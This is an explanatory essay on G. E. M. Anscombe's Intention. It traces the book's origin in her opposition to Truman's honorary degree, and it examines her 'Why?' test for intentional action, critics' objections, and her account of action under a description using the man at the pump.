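# Anscombe's account of intentional action and the question "Why?" as a test of agency

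## What was Anscombe trying to explain?

G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is a short book, in fifty-two numbered sections, about the difference between what people do intentionally and what they do by accident, by reflex or without noticing. Anscombe (1919–2001) taught philosophy at Oxford and later held a chair at Cambridge. She attended Ludwig Wittgenstein's lectures at Cambridge in the 1940s and became the chief English translator of his work after he died in 1951. Michael Thompson, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), calls *Intention* the founding document of contemporary philosophy of action, the field that asks what it is to act and how reasons bear on what people do.

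The book's central test is whether it makes sense to ask the agent "Why are you doing that?", meaning "What is your reason?" If it does, the action is intentional, even when she answers that she has no particular reason. It makes sense to ask a man why he is sawing a plank. But if we ask him why he is making a squeaky noise with the saw, he may say that he didn't know he was, in which case the question does not apply.

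### The Truman degree

The book grew out of a public quarrel, which Wiseman reconstructs from newspapers and letters in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*. On 1 May 1956 Convocation, the assembly of Oxford's academics, considered an honorary degree for Harry Truman, the former American president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anscombe, then at Somerville College, spoke against it, arguing that Truman was guilty of mass murder. She lost heavily. According to The Tablet's *How Elizabeth Anscombe's protest changed the course of moral philosophy*, three others voted with her, but two newspapers at the time reported that nobody had called out against the proposal. Truman received the degree on 20 June, and Anscombe published her speech as a pamphlet, *Mr Truman's Degree*.

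Anscombe, who was not a pacifist, argued in the pamphlet that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. Part of the pamphlet appears in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*. The word "choosing" matters because a killing has to be intentional to be murder, and in 1956 Anscombe thought nobody could seriously deny that Truman's killing was intentional. But one speaker in favour of the degree had come close to denying it, protesting that signing an order was not enough to make Truman responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, defences of this kind rest on an unstated view of what an action is, and her opposition to that view led to her later work on intention.

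In 1957 Anscombe met a sharper version of the defence. On 14 February she gave a BBC radio talk in which she mocked Oxford's moral philosophers for judging acts by their consequences, and indignant letters followed in *The Listener*. The philosopher P. H. Nowell-Smith wrote to ask what exactly Truman's "act" had been. If it was only the signing of an order, he argued, Anscombe could condemn it only for its consequences, which was what she objected to others doing. If it included the killing, why did it not also include the saving of whatever lives the surrender saved? Anscombe granted that the difficulty was "colossal" and replied with the example of someone who at one stroke sends chocolates through the post, poisons an aunt and secures a legacy. She added in a later letter that she lectured on such problems in Oxford, and those lectures, given between January and March 1957, became *Intention*.

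The book contains almost no ethics, which may surprise readers who come to it from this history. Illtyd Trethowan, who reviewed it for *The Tablet* in January 1958, thought that an analysis of intention without ethical questions was bound to reach rather unimportant conclusions. Anscombe explained the omission that same month in her essay "Modern Moral Philosophy", where she argued that moral philosophy should wait until there is an adequate philosophy of psychology, which requires an account of what a human action is and how the agent's intention affects its description. Wiseman therefore reads *Intention* as preparatory work for ethics. The publication dates support this reading, as does the book's main example, a man who pumps poisoned water into a house full of murderous party chiefs.

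### Three uses of one word

People speak of intention in three ways. "I am going to take a walk" expresses an intention to do something later. "She jumped intentionally" describes a past action as intentional. "She left with the intention of fetching him" gives the intention with which she acted. In §1, which Holton reprints in full in *Anscombe I*, Anscombe warns against mistaking any one of these for the whole topic. A person can jump intentionally without a thought for what comes next, but someone who considered only the first use might conclude that intention always concerns the future. Idle doodling can be intentional without any further aim, which someone could miss by considering only the third.

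Anscombe finds it implausible that "intention" has three senses, though accepting this would be an easy way to avoid the trouble. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, explains her view by contrasting the word with "bank", which has more than one sense, so nobody expects a single theory to cover both rivers and money. Anscombe hardly argues for her view in §1. Instead, she suggests that people who appeal to "different senses" of a word that plainly has one sense do not yet understand the concept it stands for.

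Anscombe argues in later sections that the uses of "intention" depend on one another, unlike the uses of "bank". In §23 she imagines being asked why she is going upstairs. She could answer "I am going to fetch my camera", "I am fetching my camera" or "in order to fetch my camera". Grammatically, the first announces a future action, the second reports a present one and the third states a further intention, but the questioner learns the same thing from each. In §20 she supposes that there is no such thing as saying what one is going to do, or as doing one thing for the sake of another, so that the only possible answer to "Why?" is "For no particular reason". She concludes that there would then be no question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason, and no intentional action.

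Clark, in a review of *Essays on Anscombe's Intention*, considers an intention that is never acted on. A man says that he is going to buy some shoes after dinner and then does nothing about it. He is not yet doing anything that his words could explain, as the camera explains going upstairs. Clark points out that the camera passage is about someone who is already moving, and it may not apply to this man. Anscombe wrote that the three uses are equivalent only "to a certain extent". Holton, in *Anscombe II*, takes her to mean that they can diverge in particular cases but could not diverge in general, and the text probably doesn't support a stronger claim.

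### Predicting a failure and intending one

Anscombe begins with intentions for the future, and with a sentence that two students might both use: "I am going to fail this exam." One of them has failed every other exam in the course. The other means to fail, because she wants to annoy her parents. Asking them why shows the difference. The first student gives evidence that she will fail, so her remark was a prediction. The second expressed an intention, because she gives her wish to annoy her parents as a reason for acting, something that in her eyes favours failing, and not as evidence that she will fail.

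Anscombe uses "prediction" more widely than this. In §2 she lets it cover orders and expressions of intention as well as "estimates of the future", her term for predictions in the everyday sense. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, explains this wider use as a way of resisting the idea that someone who says "I am going to take a walk" is reporting her own state of mind. On Anscombe's view, the speaker is talking about the walk, and her statement can be false either because she is lying or because she never goes. Anscombe argues in §2 that if such a statement only described the speaker's present state of mind, it would be hard to see why intention should have any essential connection with the future. *Anscombe's Intentions*, a comparison of the book's successive printings, reproduces this argument.

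Speaks noticed a complication in the contrast between evidence and reasons. The second student might answer "Because I always do what I want", which looks like evidence that she will fail. But it is evidence only if we assume that she intends to fail, so it presupposes the intention and cannot be what makes her remark an expression of one. The distinction survives this objection, but its real weakness is that it relies on the notion of a reason for acting, which nobody has yet explained. Anscombe acknowledges in §5 that asking which sense of "Why?" she means is the same as asking what a reason for acting is. To make progress, she turns from what people say they will do to what they are doing.

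### Beginning with what people do

In §4, Anscombe says that what a man actually does is "the first" thing a philosopher of intention should consider. She is responding to the opposite view, which can seem natural because a man may form a complete intention and never carry it out, either because something prevents him or because he changes his mind. It is natural to infer from this that intentions are hidden in the mind, that we must look for them there, and that what he does is the last thing we need consider.

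Her reason for saying so is that we can usually look at someone and say what he is doing, such as reading or crossing the road. What we say will mostly agree with what he would say himself, and it will mostly name something he intends. This doesn't require her to deny that people have inner lives, and in the same section she allows that an intention can remain "a purely interior thing". Holton raises the suspicion that she is a behaviourist, someone who thinks that talk about the mind is really talk about behaviour, but dismisses it.

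The appeal to ordinary life is weak as an argument about what intentions are. As Speaks observes, physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but it does not follow that electrons depend on blips. He suggests a more charitable reading, on which Anscombe tries to explain expressions of intention by themselves, finds that she cannot, and concludes that the explanation must go through intentional action. On this reading, Anscombe sets out a strategy in §4 and has to show in the rest of the book that it works. Most philosophers of action have since taken the opposite approach and explained intentional action through intention. Kieran Setiya, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), traces the majority view to Donald Davidson, who decided in the 1970s that someone can intend to do a thing without having taken any step towards it. Setiya's example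 is a reviewer who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. If intention is a mental state in that case, it seems reasonable to suppose that the same state is present when the reviewer starts writing.

The two approaches differ over a question that Wittgenstein asked in §621 of his *Philosophical Investigations*: what is left over if I subtract my arm's going up from my raising it? The question assumes that raising my arm consists of the movement plus some separate ingredient, perhaps an act of will or an intention. Holton thinks that Wittgenstein was probably rejecting this assumption, and that Anscombe certainly rejected it. The assumption does not follow from the fact that my arm goes up if I raise it. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but there is no independent ingredient that could be added to being coloured to get red.

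One can reject Wittgenstein's sum and still believe that intention is a mental state. Setiya distinguishes the project of building action out of mere movements from a more modest one, which takes it for granted that I am raising my arm and asks what more is involved in raising it intentionally. Anscombe needs a further argument against the modest project, and she attempts one in §19. Suppose that some feature, *I*, accompanies a movement and makes it intentional, and that a man grasps a hammer by moving his hand. Whatever makes this movement a grasping of the hammer has no bearing on whether *I* occurs, unless we imagine that the man guesses his muscular contractions will end in his grasping the hammer, and that this guess produces the right *I*. Anscombe clearly expects her reader to find this absurd. Someone who thinks intention is a mental state may not, since what people intend does depend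 on what they know about their surroundings, and the guess about muscles is a caricature of that knowledge.

### A definition or a description?

Readers also disagree about what kind of claim Anscombe is making with the test. Speaks presents it as a definition, on which someone acts intentionally if and only if the right sense of "Why?" applies to what she does. He then looks for counterexamples, both intentional actions that fail the test and unintentional ones that pass. He also considers a more cautious view of the link Anscombe draws between intentional action and the agent's knowledge of it. On this view, the link is something a theory of action must explain, not the theory itself.

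Wiseman thinks that philosophers who look for a theory in Anscombe's book misunderstand what kind of book it is. People can already tell an expression of intention from a prediction, or a reason from a cause, but they can't say what the difference is. Anscombe's task is to describe accurately how they use the concept of intention. Wiseman reads even Anscombe's statement that agents know their intentional actions without observation as part of the description of when the question "Why?" applies, not as a claim based on a theory of knowledge. Some of the earliest readers, including Judith Jarvis in her 1959 review, took the book in much this way. Others found it unfinished. P. L. Heath complained in 1960 that it had hardly got beyond a first draft, and philosophers have been trying to complete Anscombe's account ever since.

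McGinn accepts much of Wiseman's reading, with a reservation. Anscombe follows Wittgenstein in examining how words function in the activities to which they belong. But she opens her book by asking whether intention is one concept in all its uses, a question Wittgenstein would not typically have asked, and it leads her to conclusions about the concept's essential nature that have no counterpart in his work.

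The text offers some support for both readings. In 1957 Anscombe opened §6 with "To justify the proposed account", but for the second edition, in 1963, she changed "justify" to "clarify". According to *Anscombe's Intentions*, this revision weakens her claim considerably, which supports Wiseman's reading. But the table of contents in the second edition still has intentional actions "defined" as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" is given application, and Wiseman herself quotes Anscombe's remark that the question picks out "all and only" a man's intentional actions. So the test has to draw the line in the right place on either reading. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a definition, whereas a description of how people use a concept can tolerate a few odd cases at the edges, and to overturn it a critic would have to show that Anscombe has the ordinary cases wrong.

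## When does the question "Why?" apply to what someone does?

Speaks separates three uses of "why", and Anscombe's test relies on only one, the request for a person's reason for acting. If someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries and we ask why, "That's what the sign said" gives her evidence. If she says that all the lights in the house went out, "We blew a fuse" gives a cause. If she says that a man suddenly left a lecture and went back to his office, "He needed more coffee" gives his reason for acting. Grammar doesn't distinguish these uses. "Why did the leaf fall off the tree?" has the same form as "Why did he leave his wife?", but the leaf had no reason for falling.

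Anscombe needs to identify the question that asks for a reason without relying on the idea of a reason for acting. It isn't enough to say that we ask it about things people do when we aren't asking for evidence. Someone who knocked a cup off the table may explain that she did it because she was startled. As Anscombe points out in §5, this answers a question "Why?" about something the person did, but being startled was not her reason for doing it.

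Anscombe begins with the cases in which the question "Why?" does not apply. Anyone who asks it assumes that the other person is acting intentionally. In an example from Frey (2023), Smith asks Jones why he is waking up poor Fido. If Jones rejects the assumption that he is waking the dog intentionally, then in Anscombe's terms he refuses the question application. If he accepts the assumption, he gives the question application, whatever he goes on to say about his reasons.

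### Answers that refuse the question

The simplest way to refuse the question "Why?" is to say "I was not aware I was doing that" (§6). Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, imagines a gardener spraying his lawn with grass killer that he believes is weed killer. A neighbour asks, "Why are you spraying grass killer on your lawn?" The gardener replies that he had no idea it was grass killer. He was spraying grass killer, but not intentionally. If the neighbour had asked why he was spraying his lawn, he could have said that he wanted to kill the weeds. So a refusal applies to the action as the questioner described it, and the same action may still be intentional under another description. The refusal must also be sincere, since someone who had read the label could pretend not to know.

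A person can know what she is doing and still refuse the question "Why?" if she knows it only because she noticed it. In §8, Anscombe gives the example of someone who notices that she has operated the traffic lights by crossing the road. Speaks describes a patient in physical therapy who sees in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles. She can't say that she is unaware of the movement, but it would be absurd to ask for her reason for making it. Speaks concludes that ignorance is too narrow a ground for refusal, and that Anscombe must require the agent to know what she is doing without observation, meaning without perceiving or inferring it from some separate sign. Anscombe's answer in the traffic-light case already commits her to this requirement.

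Anscombe's standard example of knowledge without observation is knowing the position of one's own limbs. A man can usually say that his knee is bent without working it out from a tingle in the knee. Holton wonders whether this is really knowledge without observation, since many people now class the sense of one's own body as perception. But to sort these cases, Anscombe needs only the familiar difference between knowing that one's arm is moving and finding out by looking in a mirror.

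People also refuse the question by saying that what they did was involuntary (§7). This answer is harder for Anscombe to use, because if "involuntary" just means "not intentional", her account of intentional action would be circular. The word often does depend on intention. In one of her examples, a man aims a blow at someone, meaning to harm him, and does him an involuntary benefit. We cannot say what was involuntary about the benefit without mentioning what the man meant to do.

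### The jerk, the knee and the crocodile

In §8, Anscombe defines one class of involuntary movements without using "voluntary", "intended" or any similar word. She starts with what a person knows about himself without observation. From this she picks out bodily movements described in purely physical terms, which includes "his leg jerked" but not "he recoiled". She then keeps only those movements whose causes nobody could know without observation.

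The odd jerk that the whole body sometimes gives on falling asleep meets all these conditions. The sleeper knows without observation that he jerked, but he doesn't know the cause in this way. The movements of the gut in digestion fall outside the class because we know of them only through observation. Anscombe can leave them out because anyone asked why he made them could refuse the question on the ground that he was unaware of them or had merely observed them.

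Speaks adds the example of the reflex kick when a doctor taps the knee. The patient can tell with his eyes shut that his leg has kicked. According to Speaks, the patient does not know without observation that the tap caused the kick. This is plausible if he has learned about the reflex from other people or from earlier visits to the doctor. The example is less clear than the jerk on falling asleep, because the patient feels the tap just before his leg moves and may be ready to say that the tap caused the kick.

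Asked why he leapt backwards, a man says that a crocodile's leap and bark made him jump. He had to see and hear the crocodile, but he did not have to observe the bark making him jump. Anscombe says at the end of §9 that in such cases the causation itself is among the things known without observation. His jump may be just as involuntary as the sleeper's jerk, yet her definition does not cover it. She claims to have defined only one class of involuntary movements, and she needs some other way to exclude jumps and gasps.

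### Falling because one is dizzy

Speaks at first reads §§5–8 as giving a complete definition, on which someone does a thing intentionally if she knows without observation both that she is doing it and what is causing it. He then gives the counterexample of a woman who falls over because she is drunk or dizzy. She knows that she is falling without having to look in a mirror. She also knows that she is falling because she is dizzy, and may even feel the dizziness bringing her down. She meets both conditions, but she is not falling intentionally.

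Anscombe did not hold the definition that this refutes. In her summary in §16, which Holton reprints, she says that some involuntary actions have causes that the agent knows without observation, so knowledge of the cause cannot be what makes an action intentional. She calls such a cause a mental cause, meaning something the agent can report as having produced what she did, whether or not it was her reason. The man who jumped at the crocodile can report one, and so can the dizzy woman if she feels the dizziness pulling her over. Anscombe excludes both of them with the further condition that "Why?" does not have the sense she is after if the answer gives evidence or states a cause, "including a mental cause". "Because I'm dizzy" explains the woman's fall by stating a cause, but it does not give anything she saw in favour of falling.

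Readers describe this condition differently. For Singh, the question also fails to apply when the answer states a cause. In Holton's lecture notes, the question does apply in cases of mental causation, though the answer gives only a cause. Anscombe's wording in §16 favours Singh's reading. On either reading, she can exclude the dizzy fall only if she can tell a mental cause from a reason, and in §15 she admits that this distinction is not always sharp. "I put it down because he told me to" might state either. The fall is therefore not a counterexample to her account, but it shows that the knowledge conditions of §§6–8 are not sufficient for intentional action.

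§16 also lists the answers that do give a reason. The agent may mention something in the future that she is aiming at. She may interpret what she is doing, as when someone says he acted out of friendship. Or she may mention something in the past, provided she sees it as good or bad and her action as doing good or harm in return, as in revenge.

### The empty pocket

People do many things without having a reason of any of these kinds. Someone doodling during a meeting, if asked why, might say "For no particular reason" or "I just thought I would". Anscombe argues in §17 that the question "Why?" still applies here, just as the question of how much money I have in my pocket still applies when I answer "None". The doodler accepts that she was doing something for which she could have had a reason, and reports that she had none.

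The doodler was therefore acting intentionally, but not for a reason. Singh thinks that Anscombe distinguishes acting intentionally from acting for a reason, but notes that some of Michael Thompson's remarks suggest she treats them as the same. In his review, Clark cites Richard Moran and Martin Stone for the similar point that Anscombe says the question "Why?" applies wherever there is intention, but does not say that it always has an answer.

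Anscombe also accepts "I don't know why I did it" as an answer. The speaker need not mean that the action had some unknown cause. She observes that people say this when their action seems to call for a special reason and they had none, and that people caught in trivial crimes say it rather often. A shoplifter who says he doesn't know why he took the pen has not denied that he took it intentionally.

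The answer "For no particular reason" does not always make sense, however. In §18 Anscombe imagines a man who hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. If he told us he just thought he would, we could only suppose he was joking or trying to mystify us. As she puts it in her summary of the section, we cannot understand the man who says these words, although there is nothing wrong with the words themselves. An idle action has to be slight enough for us to see how someone might do it without a reason.

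### If nobody ever had a reason

People can do some things for no particular reason, but Anscombe holds that there would be no intentional action if they did everything that way. Speaks finds two arguments for this view in §20.

If such people used "intentional" to describe a style of moving, much as "sad" describes a look on someone's face, they would not mean what we mean by it. An action can be intentional under one description and not under another, as spraying the lawn was, but whether a face is sad doesn't depend on how we describe it.

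Speaks considers the other argument, about gasps, more important. A person who gasps knows without observation that she is gasping, just as a person who doodles knows she is doodling. We tell the two apart by the kind of answer that could be given to "Why?", but in the imagined world every answer is "I just am", which fits a gasp as well as a doodle. The pocket comparison helps to explain why this does not contradict §17. "None" is a sensible answer to "How much money have you got?" because people do carry money. If there were no such thing as money, the question could not arise, and no pocket could be empty of money in the sense that a pocket can be now.

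In §21, Anscombe criticises Aristotle's argument that everything a man does must serve some final end. She concludes only that there could be no intentional action unless people sometimes acted for the sake of something further.

Speaks objects that this confuses having a concept with the existence of something the concept describes. Suppose that only one intentional action ever takes place in some world, and the agent does it for no reason. Her neighbours might have no concept of intentional action and no way of picking out what she did. That would not make her action unintentional, just as the absence of zoologists did not prevent dinosaurs from existing.

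How serious this is depends on which of Anscombe's formulations we take. In the body of the book she says that without the question "Why?", and answers that give reasons, the *concept* of intentional action would not exist. Speaks's lonely agent is not a counterexample to that claim. In the table of contents she says that intentional action itself would not exist. To support this, she needs to show that intentional action is like scoring a goal, which nobody could do in a world without football. Wittgenstein made a similar claim about rules in §199 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where he denied that only one person could ever have followed a rule, and only once. Anscombe may have had something like this in mind, but Speaks is right that §20 does not argue for it.

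### Does "no reason" correct the questioner?

In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien argues directly against the pocket comparison. She disputes the claim that if an action is intentional, the question asking for the agent's reason applies to it. She thinks many philosophers have taken this claim from Anscombe, including some who disagree with Anscombe about much else. She does not present her argument as an interpretation of *Intention*.

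O'Brien begins with the logic of questions. "Why did you steal the tarts?" presupposes that you stole them. "Because they looked so good" is a direct answer, while "I didn't steal the tarts!" is a corrective answer, which contradicts that presupposition. A question is sound if at least one of its direct answers is true. O'Brien proposes that a question applies to an action only if the question is sound, since a question with a false presupposition is a faulty one to ask.

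By this standard, the question about the pocket is sound. Its direct answers are amounts of money, and zero is an amount. The questioner may be surprised to hear "None", but she hadn't presupposed that there was anything in the pocket. Suppose instead that someone idly raises her hand and we ask her why. Direct answers, such as "to stretch my muscles" or "to catch my friend's attention", would let us see what appealed to her about raising it. "No reason" corrects our assumption that something had appealed to her, rather than giving a direct answer. The question was therefore unsound and did not apply, although she raised her hand intentionally.

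O'Brien considers two ways to save the claim. One is to give up the demand for soundness and say that the question applies whenever it elicits the agent's practical knowledge, the knowledge she has of her own intentional action. The woman with her hand up knows that she is only raising it, not raising it in order to do something else. The answer "No reason" expresses this knowledge, while "I didn't realise I was doing that!" need not express any. O'Brien allows that this may sort the cases correctly, but objects that they are now sorted entirely by whether the agent has this knowledge, which leaves the question as "a theoretical third wheel". It also doesn't help to say that the purpose of the question was always to elicit such knowledge. When people ask "Why?" in everyday life, they want to know what the agent saw in her action, and a question redefined to ask for practical knowledge is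 one that philosophers have made up to fit the theory.

The other repair restricts the claim to paradigmatic intentional actions and treats idle ones as defective examples. O'Brien replies that we would then need to know what makes an action paradigmatic, and that raising a hand idly has most of the features we could ask of a paradigm. The woman knows what she is doing, knows how to do it, and controls her movement so that it matches her plan. O'Brien agrees that adults rarely act without a reason, but she attributes this to their developed rational capacities, which lead them to act mostly when something recommends the action. They mostly form beliefs and preferences in the same way, so we ask for their reasons for those too, but we don't conclude that being open to such a question is part of what a belief is.

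### What defenders can say

Much of this depends on the demand for soundness, which Anscombe would probably have rejected. O'Brien herself quotes Anscombe as saying that the answers that make the question apply are "more extensive in range" than those that give reasons. We still need an account of how a question can apply to something when none of its direct answers is true.

O'Brien quotes John Schwenkler, author of a 2020 guide to *Intention*, as saying that an intentional action is something for which one can sensibly ask for a reason, just as a competitive game is something about which one can sensibly ask who won. O'Brien uses the comparison to build her second repair, but it also suggests a simpler reply. When a chess game ends in a draw, "Who won?" has no true direct answer if the direct answers are the players' names, yet it is still a good question to ask about a chess game. A player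 who says "Nobody, it was a draw" has told us how the game came out, and "No particular reason" is a similar reply to "Why?". A player who says "We weren't playing, we were putting the pieces away" has refused the question, as has someone who responds to "Why?" with "I didn't know I was doing that".

This seems a good answer to the charge that the test misclassifies idle actions, but it does less to answer the complaint about the third wheel. We can ask who won a chess game because chess has rules for winning. O'Brien can say that, in the same way, something about the agent explains why the question "Why?" applies to intentional action.

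Here a defender can turn to Teichmann (2014), who argues in *Why “Why?”?* against philosophers who treat Anscombe's question as a heuristic device, a convenient way of pointing to something they could describe without it. O'Brien expects Teichmann to object to stating Anscombe's claim as a necessary condition at all, because he thinks her interest in everyday uses of language should guide how we read her. A defender who follows Teichmann can deny that practical knowledge provides a separate explanation, because we understand what it is for someone to know what she is doing, in the relevant way, partly by understanding how she can answer for it when asked. Frey's reading offers some support, since it holds that Anscombe first raises the requirement that agents know what they are doing while examining the practice of asking and answering "Why?".

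### Two criteria for one class

Campbell (2018), in *Two notions of intentional action?*, finds a puzzle in Anscombe's account. Anscombe characterises intentional actions both as those to which "Why?" applies and as a sub-class of the things a person knows without observation, but she never explains why an action that meets one description should meet the other. The connection is not obvious, since asking for someone's reason is different from asking how she knows what she is doing.

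Campbell points out that practical reasoning cannot fully explain how the two are connected, because Anscombe recognises intentional actions that involve none. The doodler knows that she is doodling, although she did not reason her way to it. The common suggestion that practical reasoning connects the two does fit an agent who reasons from something she wants to an action that serves it. She has a reason to give, and she also knows from her reasoning what she is doing. Anscombe encourages the suggestion when she says that practical knowledge can be understood only through practical reasoning.

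Campbell's solution relies on the idea that an action has a point, a term she admits is not from *Intention*. To ask "Why?" is to ask for the point of what someone is doing. The point need not be some further aim. Someone may be doing a Bob Dylan impression, and under that description there is nothing more to say about why. Intentional actions are distinctive because their point depends on the agent's recognition of it. Ordinary blinking is useful to the eye whether or not the blinker is aware of it, but when an actor blinks for the camera, his blinking has its dramatic point only because he sees it as having one. If this is right, the two criteria must agree. "Why?" is a request for something that can exist only if the agent is aware of it, so the question applies only to someone who already knows what she is doing.

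Campbell insists that this dependence is not causal. The actor's awareness is part of what makes the blink the action it is, not an earlier event that sets it off. In a companion paper, *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, Campbell suggests that practical knowledge involves intention in the way that ordinary knowledge of the world involves belief.

Speaks would explain the agreement more simply. If we ask how I can know without observation that I am walking to the refrigerator, the natural answer is that I am doing it intentionally. On his view, intentional action is more basic and explains the knowledge. Campbell treats none of these concepts as more basic than the others. She thinks each helps to explain the others, and she does not claim that anyone could understand what it is for an action to have a point without already understanding what it is for it to be intentional.

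Campbell's solution is least convincing for the case that O'Brien presses hardest, that of someone who drums her fingers on the table but sees little appeal in it. Campbell could say that the drumming, like the impression, has no point beyond itself. But if an action that the agent finds pointless can still have a point in this sense, then saying that it has one adds very little to saying that she is doing it intentionally. Someone who wanted a definition will think this defeats the purpose, but Campbell can accept it because she wanted only to show how Anscombe's concepts fit together.

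## How can one action be intentional under one description and not under another?

A man is sawing a plank. He doesn't know that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Like the gardener with the grass killer, he can tell us why he is sawing a plank but not why he is sawing Smith's. He seems to be sawing the plank intentionally and Smith's plank unintentionally, which is puzzling because there is only one plank and he is sawing it only once.

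Anscombe solves the puzzle by saying that an action is intentional only *under a description*, so what the man does is intentional as "sawing a plank" and not as "sawing Smith's plank". We can treat the squeaky noise as a separate part of what he does, which he doesn't know about, because he makes it in addition to cutting the wood. We can't treat Smith's plank the same way. As God and the Good Life's extract from §6 shows, Anscombe denies that sawing Smith's plank is something else the man does besides sawing the plank in front of him.

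We therefore cannot sort actions into two groups, intentional and unintentional, because the sawing would belong to both. In *Action, Intention and ‘Double Effect’*, Anscombe gives this as the reason Donald Davidson did not think that "intentional action" picks out a class of events.

### The man at the pump

In §23 Anscombe imagines a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody will notice until it is too late to cure them. The house is occupied by a small group of party chiefs and their families. The chiefs control a great state, are exterminating the Jews, and may be planning a world war. The poisoner has calculated that if the chiefs die, good men will come to power and govern well, and he has explained all this to the man at the pump.

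Much else is happening while the man pumps. Muscles in his arm are contracting, and his nerve fibres are producing certain substances. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one position the shadow looks like a face. The pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. Each of these facts gives a true description of what the man is doing, and Anscombe uses the question "Why?" to find the descriptions under which he is acting intentionally. The answers below are the kind she has in mind.

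| What the man is doing | His answer to "Why?" | Intentional? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Moving his arm up and down | "I'm pumping." | Yes |
| B. Operating the pump | "To replenish the water supply." | Yes |
| C. Replenishing the water supply | "To poison the people in the house." | Yes |
| D. Poisoning the inhabitants | "So that better men will get in." | Yes |
| Contracting certain muscles | "I didn't know I was." | No |
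| Casting a shadow like a face | "So I am. I hadn't noticed." | No |
| Clicking out a rhythm | "The pump just does that." | No |

The descriptions from A to D form a series in which each gives the man's aim in doing what the previous one describes. Anscombe calls this the A–D order, and she adds in §26 that the last description gives his intention in the action under all the earlier ones. If we ask him why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is poisoning the inhabitants, without mentioning the pump or the water supply. If we then ask how moving his arm does that, he will have to mention them. Read from D to A, the series resembles reasoning from an end to the means of achieving it, a likeness Anscombe takes up later in the book.

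An action can also be intentional under a description that falls outside this order. Suppose the man finds that he can control the clicking and beats out a tune to amuse himself. He can now give a reason if we ask why he is making that rhythm, so he is clicking it out intentionally. But neither the tune nor the poisoning is a means to the other. The tune belongs to a separate series of descriptions, though both series include the same arm movement.

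The man at the pump hopes to save lives as well as to kill the party chiefs. God and the Good Life includes "saving the lives of hundreds" among the descriptions under which he acts intentionally, since he could answer "Because it's my duty". Anscombe is more careful, since she requires a description to be true of what the man is doing as well as to have a suitable answer to "Why?". If the water is pouring out through a hole in the pipe, he is not replenishing the supply, even if he thinks he is. It is similarly doubtful that he is saving anyone while he pumps, because so much still has to go right. Saving lives is his further intention in everything from A to D, but it may not yet describe anything he is doing.

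### One action or four?

Anscombe asks in §26 whether the man who moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the supply and poisons the inhabitants is performing four actions or one. She answers that there is one action with four descriptions, each dependent on wider circumstances than the one before. Moving his arm operates the pump because his hand is on the handle. Operating the pump replenishes the supply because the pipe leads to the cistern, and replenishing the supply poisons the inhabitants because someone has contaminated the source. He doesn't need to make any extra movement for the later descriptions to apply.

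Speaks finds it hard to tell what is meant to count as a circumstance. The hand on the handle and the poison in the source are clear enough, since both are there while the man pumps. But the inhabitants come to harm only if they drink the water, which they may not do until the next day. Anscombe recognizes the difficulty herself when she asks in §24 when exactly the man poisons them.

Several philosophers have responded to such puzzles by counting more than one action. Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), held that a person performs a different act for each property he exhibits in acting. On this view, operating a pump and poisoning a household are two acts, and the man performs one by performing the other. Goldman argued that if they were a single act, whatever was true of one would have to be true of the other. But the man poisons the household by operating the pump, not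 the other way round. His operating the pump also makes it click, and it would be odd to say that his poisoning the household does.

Davidson, who like Anscombe thought there was only one action, replied that it sounds odd to say the poisoning made the pump click because "poisoning" is an unhelpful word for explaining a noise. It is odd for the same reason to say that the tallest man in the village made the pump click, but we wouldn't conclude that the tallest man and the man at the pump are two people. The word "by" behaves similarly, because saying how someone did a thing is a way of explaining it, and whether an explanation succeeds depends on how we describe things.

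It is harder to say when the killing happens. If the man finishes pumping on Monday and the party chiefs die in June, then on Davidson's view, by Monday evening he has done everything he needs to do to kill them, though they are still in good health. Davidson accepts this, but says that nobody can truly describe Monday's pumping as a killing until somebody has died. Similarly, the discoverer of relativity was born in 1879, though nobody could have said so at the time. Judith Thomson says instead that the killing goes on until June, with the pumping as its first part. *Counting Actions*, a study of the dispute, treats Davidson's, Goldman's and Thomson's positions as the three basic views, and begins by defending Davidson's.

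Anscombe returned to the subject in "Under a Description" (1979), where she explained that "under the description" goes with "intentional" and not with "action". She complained that readers had taken her phrase to name a peculiar kind of object, as if the action-under-the-description-"sawing a plank" were one thing, which was intentional, and the action-under-the-description-"sawing Smith's plank" were another, which was not. She compared the case to that of a man who receives one salary in one capacity and a different salary in another. The same man draws both salaries, and in the same way a single action can be intentional under one description and not under another.

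She also thought that Goldman was arguing at cross purposes with her, which seems right. Goldman was proposing a theory of what acts are, in which each new property makes a new act. Anscombe was pointing out that a man who says he is pumping, and then says he is poisoning the household, has not mentioned a second thing he is doing at the same time, as he would if he said he was also whistling. Goldman could agree and say, in his own terms, that the man performs four acts with one movement of his arm, each of them intentionally. The test works equally well with either way of counting acts, because it depends only on which descriptions the agent can answer for.

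### Two men who do not care

The man in §23 wants the party chiefs dead. In §25 Anscombe changes the story so that the man pumps water to the house every day for a living. He still knows that the water will poison the people who drink it, but when we ask him why he is poisoning them, he says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job.

Anscombe holds that this answer falls outside the range that makes an action intentional. The man intentionally replenishes the water supply, but he does not intentionally poison the household, even though he knows that his pumping poisons them. He can't refuse the question "Why?" on the ground that he was unaware of what he was doing, but he can refuse it by answering "I didn't care about that." The question does apply when someone answers "For no particular reason." The difference seems to be that a person who doodles for no particular reason accepts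 that doodling was what she was up to, whereas the regular pumper does not accept that poisoning people was what he was up to. He pumps to earn his wages, and he would have pumped clean water in the same way for the same pay.

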